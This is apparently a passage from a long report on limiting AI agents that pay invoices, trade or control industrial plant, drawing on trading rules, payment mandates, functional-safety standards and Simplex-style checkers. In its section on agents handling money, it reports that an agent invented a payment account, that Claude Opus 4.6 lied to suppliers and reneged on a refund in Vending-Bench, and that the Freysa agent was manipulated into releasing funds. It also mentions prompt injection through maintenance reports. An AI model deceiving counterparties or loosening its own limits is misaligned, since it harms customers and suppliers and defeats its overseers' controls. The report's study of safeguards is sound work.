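The strongest objection to restricting agents is that financial firms stopped approving each order long ago. *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, notes that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. If a program can send thousands of orders to a stock exchange without a person approving each one, it seems odd to forbid an agent to pay a £300 invoice.

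The programs have this freedom subject to conditions. In the United States, brokers with direct access to an exchange must follow Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). In the EU, the detailed requirements are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), usually called RTS 6.

| Condition | US market access rule | EU's RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits before an order leaves** | Reject orders that would exceed a credit or capital limit, have an inappropriate price or size, or look like duplicates | Block orders outside set prices, values and volumes, and limit the number of messages |
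| **Repetition** | Covered only by the check for duplicates | Disable a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee re-enables it |
| **Kill switch** | Not specified | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
| **Testing** | Not specified | Test away from live systems, launch with preset limits, and stress-test yearly at twice the recent peak volume |
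| **Monitoring** | Send trade reports immediately to surveillance staff | Watch trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| **Responsibility** | The chief executive certifies the controls every year | Someone designated by senior management authorises each deployment |

Under the US rule, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, so a customer who trades through the broker cannot loosen them. In the EU, a firm that gives clients electronic access must also be the only one able to change the limits on their orders. The programs therefore trade without approval, but within limits that they and their users cannot loosen.

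ESMA (2017) considers a kill switch essential when an algorithm isn't behaving as expected, but the requirement covers only orders that have not yet been executed. If Knight had used a kill switch after 45 minutes, it would still have held $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. Limits on which orders can be sent matter more, because they can prevent the trade.

These conditions answer much of the objection, but they do not guarantee safety. The US rule already applied to Knight, whose own review had concluded that the firm complied. In that review, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, which the SEC said was not what the rule required. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under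 the rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Compliance has remained uneven. After a flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022, EU supervisors examined firms' controls on outgoing orders. ESMA reports that most firms had built these controls into their trading, but practices differed and were not always robust.

The objection shows that automated payments and trades should not be banned outright, but it does not justify giving an agent access to an account without similar limits. Few accounts departments have a safeguard comparable to an exchange's ability to pause trading for five seconds.

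### Would a language-model agent meet the conditions?

Limits on outgoing orders suit a language-model agent well because they check an order's price, size and destination the same way whether a formula or a language model produced it. The US rule makes no exception for AI-generated orders.

An AI agent is harder to test than a conventional program. ESMA says that algorithms must be "testable and controllable". It describes an algorithm as a computerised set of instructions or rules that autonomously determines at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing or quantity. Firms can test an agent on thousands of past cases, but they cannot list in advance everything it might read, and repeating a test may give a different answer. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for a conventional program.

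A firm must also retest after any material change. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting when they retrain a machine-learning component or replace an outside provider, and it warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change. Agents change in more ways than most trading programs do. The developer may update the model, and staff may reword the agent's instructions or connect another tool. If the agent keeps notes from earlier tasks, its behaviour can change without anyone altering the software.

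Most firms would rent the model from another company but would remain fully responsible for it. ESMA expects a firm to understand the algorithms it uses and to be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent. A firm can easily suspend an agent if it controls the agent's connection to the market, but understanding the agent is much harder, because even the developers of large language models cannot fully explain why a model gave a particular answer.

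Firms would still have these duties if their agents only proposed trades. ESMA says that trading is algorithmic if a computer determines part of an order, even when a person authorises each one. That rule fits the evidence that people approve too readily. Firms whose software only alerts a trader to an opportunity are outside the definition, provided the trade itself is not algorithmic.

Naming a responsible person gets harder as the number of agents grows. RTS 6 requires a firm to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Hsu and colleagues cite the bank BNY's report that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform. They point out that on such platforms, a fault like overly broad credentials can appear in every agent at once.

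Regulators have mostly applied existing rules rather than written new ones for agents. The law firm Macfarlanes reports in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* that the EU's trading rules do not explicitly mention AI, but ESMA expects firms to consider its influence in their annual self-assessments. ESMA's briefing is not binding. In the United States, the federal banking agencies issued guidance on managing model risk in April 2026. Hsu and colleagues report that it excludes generative and agentic AI, and argue that this has made it harder for regulators and banks to discuss the risks of agents in common terms. This exclusion does not exempt a bank's agents from other rules, such as those on market access.

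### How agents have handled money

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a real but very small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told people to send payments to an account it had made up.

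Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models and better tools had largely ended the loss-making weeks. It attributed much of the improvement to requiring the agent to follow procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price. Staff could still lead the agent into mistakes. It was ready to agree to a contract to buy onions months later at a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that US law bans trading in onion futures.

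Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. In its second version, an agent starts with $500 and tries to end a simulated year with as much money as possible. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, the previous leader. Developers have released stronger models since then.

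Opus 4.6 earned some of this money by cheating. It promised a customer a refund, then decided not to pay it, and it lied to suppliers to get better prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, so this was another case of specification gaming. A firm that chose an agent by profit alone might pick one whose conduct would get the firm sued.

Agents that hold funds have also lost them to strangers. In November 2024, the developers of an agent called Freysa gave it control of a pot of cryptocurrency, told it never to release the money, and charged people a fee to try to change its mind. The sender of the 482nd message won about $47,000 by convincing the agent that its payment function was for receiving money. Freysa was a game that rewarded attacks, so it cannot show how often agents lose money in ordinary use. But like the code freeze at Replit, it shows that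 an instruction is not a substitute for an enforced limit.

### Binding a payment to a signed mandate

Several companies are trying to build such limits into the payment itself. Google announced one scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. It relies on mandates, digitally signed statements of what a customer has authorised. A customer who is present signs the exact basket and price, while one who wants the agent to shop alone signs conditions beforehand, such as the type of product and a spending limit.

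If anyone alters the text of a signed mandate, the digital signature no longer matches, so the agent cannot raise its own spending limit undetected. The seller or payment company can check the mandate before accepting the payment, and everyone has evidence of what the customer agreed to if there is a dispute. IMDA lists other protocols for agentic commerce from OpenAI, Alipay and Google, so a seller may have to support more than one.

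Mandates work best when they are narrow. The finance officer could sign one that lets the payments agent send up to £480 to one bank account for one invoice, within a week. If a forged email caused the agent to use a different account, the payment would fail. A mandate to "pay suppliers up to £50,000 this month" would let the same payment through. Even a narrow mandate gives no protection if it contains the fraudster's account number when the officer signs it.

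### Limits for the payments agent

The firm can apply the lessons from trading with its existing payment technology. Suppose the payments agent may pay up to £500 without approval, and a fault makes it pay the same £500 invoice every second. The cap on each payment would not stop this. The firm would lose £30,000 a minute, or £1.35 million in the 45 minutes that Knight took to stop its router.

If small payments normally total about £15,000 a day, the firm could set a daily cap of £20,000. The faulty agent would reach the cap after 40 payments. A check for duplicate invoices would stop the agent after the first payment, but might miss a similar fault that gave each payment a new invoice number.

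| Control | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Cap on each payment** | A single very large mistake | Many small ones |
| **Daily cap** | A large total loss in one day | The same loss every day until somebody notices |
| **Payee list** | Payments to strangers | Overpaying a known supplier, or paying a fraudulent account already on the list |
| **Delay before sending** | Harm from any mistake that staff notice in time | Mistakes that nobody looks for |

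The payee list should contain bank account numbers as well as names, because a common fraud is to send a real supplier's invoice with new bank details. The agent should not be able to add an account. A staff member could add one after calling the supplier on a number the firm already had, rather than one printed on the invoice. Restricting payments to known suppliers also makes mistakes easier to correct, since a supplier that wants more business has a reason to return an overpayment.

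The payments are supervised if the bank holds each one until the next working day and a clerk reviews the list that morning, because the firm can then cancel a mistake before the money leaves. The delay gives little protection without the review. If nobody looks at the list for five working days, the firm could lose £100,000 even with the daily cap.

On a busy day, the agent may reach the cap while good invoices are still waiting, some of them urgent. Under RTS 6, a trading firm may submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after its risk staff have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. The finance officer could release an urgent payment in the same way, without raising the cap for other payments.

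The bank should enforce all these limits, and the agent should have no login that can change them.

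## Why is live industrial control kept at lower autonomy levels?

Engineers and regulators usually keep AI systems in live industrial control at lower autonomy levels, where the system advises people or waits for their consent. The most obvious reason is that one wrong setting in a chemical plant could kill someone, whereas limits on payments work partly because a firm can choose a loss it could survive. Engineers and regulators also argue that some processes move faster than people can react, that trained models go out of date and are hard to certify, that new connections help attackers, and that operators forget how to take over.

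Conventional controllers already move valves without approval, so anyone arguing for lower autonomy levels has to explain why AI should have less freedom than these controllers. Some arguments apply to any learned controller, meaning one trained on data rather than programmed with rules by an engineer, while others apply only to language models. Learned controllers already run parts of some plants, so none of these arguments shows that learned control is impossible.

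### Harm that nobody can roll back

Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil treat an agent's changes to a code repository as reversible, but not the control commands it writes and runs for a chemical process. A programmer can restore the earlier code, but closing a valve does not recover gas that has already escaped.

Many control actions, however, such as lowering the flow to a reactor that warms slowly, can be reversed until the process passes some limit. The time this takes varies widely. A wrong setting for a warehouse's heating might do no damage for hours.

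Conventional and learned controllers can both cause irreversible harm, which is a reason to limit both. The reason is stronger for learned controllers because engineers have far less experience with them. Engineers need good evidence about a controller before it goes live, since discovering its worst mistakes in operation could cause harm that cannot be undone.

### Processes that outrun people

CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven other government agencies warn in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that when an AI system directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. For example, if a reactor overheats 90 seconds after its cooling fails, an operator who needs 110 seconds to restore the cooling will be too late.

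But speed is an equally good reason not to ask a person to approve each adjustment. A controller that corrects a flow ten times a second cannot wait for approval each time. Engineers can instead have a conventional controller move the valve and let the AI system change only the setpoint, slowly. Suppose the cooling agent can change the flow setpoint once every ten minutes, by at most 2 cubic metres an hour. Lowering it from 60 to 40 would then take at least an hour and a half, which gives an operator time to object. Engineers can therefore answer much of the argument from speed by limiting how fast the AI system can push a process towards danger.

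### Why protection stays separate from control

Engineers have long assumed that the main controller will sometimes fail. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), teaching material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines **functional safety** as the safety that active systems achieve by using electrical, electronic or programmable technology to respond to hazardous situations. It describes these systems as built on top of ordinary control to deal with dangers that the controller and the plant's own safety margins have not contained.

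In the cooling example, the protection would have its own temperature sensor, logic and valve for cutting off the raw material. If it shared a sensor with the controller and that sensor read too low, the controller would reduce the cooling and the protection would not trigger.

Two international standards cover this equipment. IEC 61508 gives general principles, and manufacturers use it to certify their products. IEC 61511 adapts those principles for plant owners and system builders in the process industry. Both use four **safety integrity levels** (SILs), which define how reliably a safety function must work. A plant chooses the level by weighing the danger against the risk it will accept. Lundteigen compares this to deciding how much snow a roof must bear, which depends on where in Norway the house stands.

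The first three columns below follow figures from Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, for protection that a plant needs no more than once a year. The last column applies the 3/*n* rule of thumb for trials without a failure.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Most dangerous failures allowed | Failure-free trials needed as proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SIL 1** | 1% to 10% | 1 in 10 demands | 30 |
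| **SIL 2** | 0.1% to 1% | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| **SIL 3** | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| **SIL 4** | 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

A demand is an occasion when the protection has to act. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that for functions that must act more often or run continuously, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour. Some controllers fall under these rules themselves, such as railway signalling, which keeps trains apart only while it is working.

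For protection that acts rarely, the risk is roughly:

**dangerous events per year = demands per year × chance that the protection fails**

Suppose a reactor reaches its temperature limit once in ten years and its protection system fails on one demand in 200, which meets SIL 2. A dangerous event would then occur about once in 2,000 years. If an AI agent controls the cooling so poorly that the reactor reaches its limit every year, a dangerous event would occur about once in 200 years, even though the protection is as good as before. Restoring the original rate would require protection that meets SIL 3.

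The calculation also assumes that whatever causes the demand leaves the protection intact. If, in one demand out of ten, the fault that causes the demand also disables the protection, the reactor still reaches its limit only once in ten years, but a dangerous event happens about once in 96 years. An AI system could create such a fault if it had permission to change both the flow and the shutdown limit, or if its login gave it access to the computer that engineers use to configure the protection.

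Independent protection therefore answers part of the case against AI control. If a learned controller cannot alter the protection and does not require it to act more often, the controller makes this kind of accident no more likely. The plant can check the second condition by counting how often the reactor approaches its limit with and without the AI system. But protection covers only hazards that somebody foresaw, and each shutdown may ruin a batch of product.

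### Proving that a learned model is safe

A learned model could instead be part of the protection, deciding when to shut the reaction down. Testing alone could hardly show that it was good enough. If one reactor needed such a shutdown once every ten years, it would take 3,000 years to observe 300 real cases.

Deliberate tests work well for a valve because it closes in much the same way in a test as in an emergency. A learned model may respond correctly to 300 simulated emergencies but wrongly to one that looks slightly different. Its training data also probably contains few safety-related edge cases, which CISA and ASD's ACSC say are difficult to capture.

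Lundteigen adds that reliability figures cannot always include systematic faults, such as a mistake in a specification. The standards therefore also regulate how people design and develop safety equipment, including the programming methods and tools. Rules about programming help less with a learned model, because much of its behaviour comes from the training data.

Engineers once had similar doubts about ordinary software. Until the 1980s, safety systems used electromechanical relays, whose wiring a person could follow. When programmable controllers arrived, many specialists objected that software was harder to understand and check, could hide faults for years, was too easy to change, and had no agreed, sound development method. Industry worked on these problems through the 1990s, and the first edition of IEC 61508 appeared in 1998. Programmable controllers are now a normal part of safety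 systems.

This history is a good reason to doubt that the barrier to AI is permanent. The comparison is limited, though, because an engineer could always read a controller's program and trace why it had shut a plant down, but can't do the same with a large neural network. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that this makes errors harder to diagnose and audits harder to pass, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. They consider it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions would be adequate in OT, and recommend interpretable models where possible. Most of this objection would not apply to a model that consists of a dozen readable rules.

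### Models that go out of date

A learned model reflects the plant that produced its training data, so it can lose accuracy when the plant changes. Engineers call this **model drift**. Suppose scale builds up inside the reactor's cooling jacket. When the jacket was clean, water flowing at 50 cubic metres an hour warmed by 10°C and carried away about 580 kilowatts of heat. At the same flow, it now warms by only 8°C and carries away about 465 kilowatts. A model trained when the jacket was clean may still recommend 50 cubic metres an hour.

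Aging equipment also causes problems for conventional control, since a setpoint that an engineer chose five years ago may now be wrong. But a controller that adjusts the flow based on the reactor's measured temperature will compensate for scale in the reactor's jacket without modeling it. Drift is therefore most dangerous when an AI system relies on predictions that nobody compares with measurements.

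CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend setting thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control. Retraining can correct drift, but it produces a new model that needs new tests. If a plant retrains every month, its operators might spend much of their time running a controller they are still learning to understand.

### New routes for attackers

An AI system that changes settings needs a way into the plant's network, and an attacker may find the same way in. CISA and ASD's ACSC are particularly concerned about connections reachable from the internet, so they prefer the plant to send data out. They recommend one-way transfers and a staging area that keeps an audit record.

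This design suits an AI system that only advises, but one that controls the plant has to send setpoints into it. A plant that follows the preference strictly therefore rules out control from the office, however good the AI system is. The preference still allows a small model that runs on the plant's own controller and needs no outside connection, so the argument is mostly about where the AI runs. However, some suppliers now sell devices with built-in AI that may need the internet to work. The agencies advise buyers to ask whether a product can run without an internet connection, and to insist on being able to switch off the AI features.

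Sending data out also creates risks. Network diagrams and descriptions of safety logic stay useful to an attacker for years, and collecting operating data in one place can help someone plan a more precise attack.

### Operators as the fallback

CISA and ASD's ACSC repeat Bainbridge's warning that people who rely on automation lose the skills to run equipment without it. They suggest training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. For example, an operator who hears a pump grinding has reason to doubt a report that it is healthy.

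Keeping an AI system at a lower autonomy level only partly prevents operators from losing skill. Operators who accept every recommendation for a year will get little practice at deciding for themselves, even if they enter each setting by hand. The loss of skill matters less if the plant can fall back on conventional automation, as the agencies recommend, though someone must still handle the faults that the automation cannot.

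False alarms are a stronger reason to start with systems that only advise. The agencies tell operators to compare a system's false positives with how often real faults occur. Suppose a model checks 500 pumps every week, and on average one is about to fail. The model detects 90 per cent of failing pumps and wrongly flags 2 per cent of healthy ones, so about ten of its 11 weekly alarms are false. A technician would inspect those ten healthy pumps if the model only advised, whereas a model acting alone would shut them down. However, a technician who finds that most alarms are false may stop responding to them.

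### Objections to language models in particular

Most of these arguments apply to any learned controller, including a small model that reads four numbers and returns one. Language models have additional weaknesses.

A language model can invent a plausible reading or fact. CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They also note that developers usually build some randomness into these models, so an engineer who tests a shutdown decision once cannot assume the model will repeat it.

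Language models can also be too slow for live control. If one takes three seconds to answer, a controller that runs ten times a second has made 30 adjustments in the meantime. Because language models process text, they are open to prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in a maintenance report. A smaller model that processes only temperatures and flows would not be affected by that instruction, but an attacker could still corrupt its output with false sensor readings.

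These are strong objections to putting a language model in a fast control loop or in the protection system. They are weaker against a model that suggests a new setpoint every hour, with a conventional controller rejecting anything outside fixed limits. Its mistakes could still waste energy or spoil the product, but a plant can measure and budget for those losses. A small numerical model may do this job better. Language models are more useful for work that involves reading, such as searching procedures and inspection reports.

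### What the nine agencies advise

The examples from CISA and ASD's ACSC largely follow that division. In them, language models are used mainly in the office, at the top of the Purdue model. At levels 2 and 3, AI detects faults, predicts maintenance needs and gives operators recommendations. At level 1, among the local controllers, small trained models may balance loads or help maintain a known safe state. These level 1 tasks come close to control, so the agencies do not treat all AI in the plant as merely advisory.

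They tell operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of concerns about safety and delays. Where AI does update control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, alternative sensor readings, and points at which a person can intervene. Recommendations from systems that only advise should go through the plant's existing process for approving changes. If that process already involves engineers who understand the equipment, it is a better safeguard than an "accept" button.

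The document is voluntary, and it advises caution about active control without banning it. It also advises operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job, which may rule out more AI projects than the advice about control does.

The agencies give reasons for their positions but no measured failure rates, so the guidance is best read as expert judgement. Contributors included BP, Australian infrastructure organisations and five companies that sell network or security products. Those five companies know the threats well, but they also benefit when customers worry about them. The weakest part of the advice is the phrase "human in the loop", which does not specify how quickly the person must be able to act or how to check that they are paying attention.

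### ExxonMobil's oil-field copilot

One of the two ExxonMobil systems that Zheng and colleagues describe helps engineers run oil and gas fields, where they have about 20,000 free-text reports to review each year. A supervising agent passes each question to a specialist agent. The specialists search databases and operating procedures, interpret drawings and pump records, look for signs of failure, and calculate the equipment size a well needs. Conventional software checks the results against fixed rules, and an engineer makes the decision.

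Zheng and colleagues rate the copilot's capability C3, but the company permits only A2, so it may advise but not act.

They give three main reasons. Nobody can check the copilot's conclusions against an independent record of the truth, whereas the company's data-repair system can compare its results with the original data. Physical actions are largely irreversible. For example, nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. Interpreting the reports also often requires knowledge that experienced engineers have never written down. At A2, a failure is a bad recommendation that an engineer may catch.

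The reasoning is sensible, but its first part also weakens the safeguard, because an engineer without an independent record can judge a recommendation only by experience and may trust it too readily. The case is also fairly weak evidence about live control, because most of the copilot's work is analysis. Zheng and colleagues do not report trying the copilot at A3, so they cannot show that the lower level prevented any accidents.

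A2 is not meant to be permanent. As automatic checks improve for particular bounded, reversible tasks, the company may move those tasks to A3 without reassessing the copilot's abilities. The permitted level therefore depends on how well people can check and reverse the work, and it can change even if the AI system stays the same.

### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027 describes the agency's own autonomy levels as "notional" and says that higher levels may need greater regulatory scrutiny.

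| Level | What the AI does | Could it affect plant safety and control? |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Nothing, because the plant does not use AI | No |
| **1, insight** | Helps people decide, or automates office processes | No |
| **2, collaboration** | Makes recommendations that a person checks and carries out | Yes |
| **3, operation** | Decides and acts while a person oversees it | Yes |
| **4, fully autonomous** | Operates and adapts without human intervention | Yes |

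The scale combines autonomy with consequences. Software that paid a nuclear plant's invoices by itself would be level 1, because it could not affect the reactor. An agent that needs an operator's consent for its commands does not clearly fit any level, because a person makes the decision but the machine carries it out.

The NRC also distinguishes automation from autonomy. A reactor protection system acts without approval when a measurement crosses a defined limit, and the NRC calls this automation because people wrote the rule in advance. In an autonomous system, training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. So the nuclear industry already accepts machines that act alone in an emergency, if people can know beforehand exactly what the machines will do. This predictability explains the greater freedom of conventional controllers better than constant human supervision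 does.

Regulators have been slower to say what evidence they would require for a learned system. The American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published shared principles in September 2024 but did not set out specific regulatory steps. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports that the NRC was still working out whether particular uses needed their own requirements. The NRC held a public workshop in September 2026 on its regulatory progress and its own use of AI.

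Some existing guidance was written for plants with people present. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, regulatory guides describe how to keep a control room habitable, with clean air and low radiation. If a plant ran without operators, that guidance might have to concentrate on protecting equipment instead. But attitudes are changing quickly. Bye (2026) writes in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that three years earlier nobody mentioned AI and nuclear power in the same sentence, and that now even regulators embrace the technology.

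### The EU's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including safety components used in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity.

The duty does not apply yet. Many of the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product laws. A system already in use by the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private water company could therefore avoid the duty for some time by installing a system early and not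 changing its design significantly.

The same regulation narrowed the definition of "safety component". A system now performs a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes systems that only improve performance or convenience. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. The cooling agent is meant to save water and power, but it might count as a safety component because a bad setpoint could overheat the reactor. Even then, it would be high-risk only if it came under another category, such as the rules for regulated products, because chemical plants are not on the list of critical infrastructure.

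The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, drawing on draft guidelines, lists an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network and a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not a system that forecasts electricity demand. The distinction is hard to follow in places. A system that detects anomalies in a power grid to support decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns is high-risk, but one that detects anomalies for a human operator to check is not, even though a person seems to make the decision in both cases.

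The Commission also excludes a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines, partly because existing safety systems work independently of it. If regulators applied the same reasoning to an AI controller that runs the process, a company that kept its safety systems separate might avoid the oversight duty for it. The company would then decide for itself how closely a person had to supervise the controller.

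## Where does AI already control physical plant without approval of each step?

Learned controllers already adjust data-centre cooling, a chemical plant in Japan and a gas plant in Saudi Arabia without anyone approving each change. A rule that AI must never write to live plant without a person's consent would forbid all of them. That is the best argument against a blanket rule, but it is limited because these controllers only read measurements and return a few settings. Language models have so far controlled heaters, a small greenhouse and an office's air conditioning, mostly in short experiments.

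Operators may still supervise many of these actions, because a slow process gives them time to reverse a bad setting. However, neither Google nor Yokogawa, the Japanese company behind the chemical and gas plant controllers, says how quickly its operators could respond.

### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the fans, ventilation and other equipment that cool Google's servers. Managers decided whether to use each recommendation, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). DeepMind said the system cut the cooling bill by 40 per cent. But operators said the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, and asked whether the system could achieve similar savings by itself.

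Google gave it direct control in several data centres in 2018. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

1. The AI system collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how much energy the cooling would use under different combinations of settings.
3. The system discards any combination that it is unsure about or that breaks the operators' safety limits, and sends the most efficient of the rest to the data centre.
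4. The data centre's own control system checks the settings against a second set of limits and then applies them.

Operators can end AI control at any time, which returns the cooling to conventional rules. Over nine months, the reduction in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12 to about 30 per cent. These are Google's own figures, and they compare the system with past performance, so a change in the weather could account for part of the gain.

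Reported savings were smaller for the direct system than for the advisory one. Different baselines may explain part of the gap, but Google had also given the direct system narrower limits, accepting smaller savings in return for safety.

### Two buildings on alternate days

A later test provides stronger evidence because it compared a learned controller with a conventional one under similar conditions. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building controls, tested the learned controller on a university campus and on a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Through reinforcement learning, the controller learned from the results of its actions which ones earned the best score, with better scores for using less energy. Every five minutes it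 read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, including which machines to run.

In each three-month test, the learned controller and Trane's conventional one ran the cooling on alternate days. The team ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy on the campus and 13 per cent less in the mixed-use building, though it saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high. Trane had tuned its own controller beforehand, which made the comparison fairly demanding, but the learned controller's developers were measuring their own product.

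The controller retrained every day and sometimes tried settings with uncertain effects in order to learn from them. Both practices would normally alarm a safety engineer. They were tolerable here because 59 fixed limits applied to every setting the model chose, and the building's management system checked each command and could change it.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this as evidence from two field experiments, not from a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre system as reinforcement learning without confirmation from a public primary source. The label matters little to the question of approval, because a learned model chose the settings either way.

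### From a chemical plant trial to regular use

A distillation column at a plant owned by the Japanese company JSR separates two substances with similar boiling points by heating them. Sudden rain or snow could disturb the process in ways that conventional automation could not correct, so operators set the valves by hand. Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, built a reinforcement-learning controller to set them instead. It had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible.

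JSR and Yokogawa spent 18 months on the project, and gave the controller access in stages:

1. It learned in a simulator that they had built from the plant's design.
2. They checked its choices against past operating data, including data from times when problems had occurred.
3. They gave it live readings and asked experienced operators whether its instructions were satisfactory.
4. They let it control the valves, but left the plant's interlocks in place. An interlock blocks an operation unless certain conditions hold.

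The controller then ran that part of the plant for 35 days in early 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reports that people had to do little more than monitor it and that the product was good enough to ship.

The trial later resumed and lasted almost a year in total, after which the plant adopted the controller for regular use. Yokogawa and the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, jointly reported that the controller used 40 per cent less steam than manual control (Yokogawa, 2023). This figure covers only the steam that keeps the liquid at the right level, so the saving for the whole plant would be smaller. The same model kept working after maintenance changed parts of the plant, and in outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C over the year.

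Only the vendor and its customer have reported these results, and both have reasons to present them favourably. Companies also rarely issue press releases about controllers they tried and removed. Even if every figure is right, the trial is weak evidence about rare accidents. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, 35 days without a serious failure are consistent with a true rate as high as one every 12 days, and a full year with one every four months. Confidence in the column's safety therefore has to come mainly from the interlocks.

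Yokogawa has also installed several of these controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, in the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* describes a similar sequence, in which the controllers trained in a simulator, Yokogawa introduced them in one part of the unit at a time, and the safety interlocks stayed intact. Preliminary results showed 10 to 15 per cent less use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases), about 5 per cent less use of power, and far fewer manual interventions. These figures also appear to come from the companies, and the article does not explain how they were measured.

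### A checker and a fallback

These projects put simpler equipment between the learned model and the machinery. Engineers can test that equipment much more thoroughly than the model, so none of the projects depended on proving that the model would always choose well.

The best-known version of this idea is the **Simplex architecture**, which computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller proposes a command, and a small, carefully verified program checks it against the plant's operating limits. If the plant gets too close to a limit, a trusted conventional controller takes over. **Runtime assurance** is the broader term for checking a system's behaviour while it runs and intervening when necessary.

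The difficult part is deciding when to take over. If the checker waits until a reactor reaches its temperature limit, the conventional controller will be too late. Engineers therefore work out which states are recoverable, meaning that the conventional controller could still keep the plant within its limits from there. The rule is then:

**accept a command only if every state the plant could reach before the next check is recoverable**

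Suppose the reactor in the cooling example normally runs at 80°C and its safety instrumented system shuts it down at 95°C. Engineers have established that the conventional controller can recover from any temperature up to 90°C by increasing the flow of water. Every ten minutes, the cooling agent may propose a flow between 40 and 60 cubic metres an hour that differs from the current flow by no more than 2. In the worst case, the reactor warms by 0.3°C a minute at a flow of 50 and by 0.4°C a minute at 48.

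| | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| **Reactor temperature** | 80°C | 87°C |
| **Proposed change in flow** | From 52 to 50 | From 50 to 48 |
| **Between 40 and 60?** | Yes | Yes |
| **Change of 2 or less?** | Yes | Yes |
| **Highest possible temperature in ten minutes** | 80 + (10 × 0.3) = 83°C | 87 + (10 × 0.4) = 91°C |
| **Result** | Accepted | Rejected |

In the morning, the programmable logic controller receives the new setpoint and adjusts the valve. In the afternoon, the checker blocks the command. Leaving the flow at 50 could take the reactor to 90°C, which leaves no margin, so the checker also gives control of the flow to the conventional controller, which adds water until the reactor cools. The agent might get control back once the temperature has stayed below 82°C for half an hour, since returning it immediately could make control switch back and forth every few minutes.

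The same change from 50 to 48 would have been acceptable in the morning, when the reactor was at 80°C, because it could have reached only 84°C. The checker also needs the reactor's temperature because a fixed range of permitted flows would either allow the change at both temperatures or block it at both.

This arrangement works the same way for a neural network that retrains every night and for a language model. But the sensors, the worst-case figures and the conventional controller must then be shown to be reliable. If the thermometer read 4°C too low in the afternoon, the checker would calculate a maximum of 87°C and accept the command, although the reactor could reach 91°C. Luo and colleagues found that temperature sensors in the buildings' cooling plants drifted over time. The agent must also be unable to edit the checker.

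Google's system similarly checks each command locally and has conventional rules to fall back on. Gasparik and colleagues describe operators choosing to switch to those rules, whereas a full Simplex design switches automatically.

### Language models in control loops

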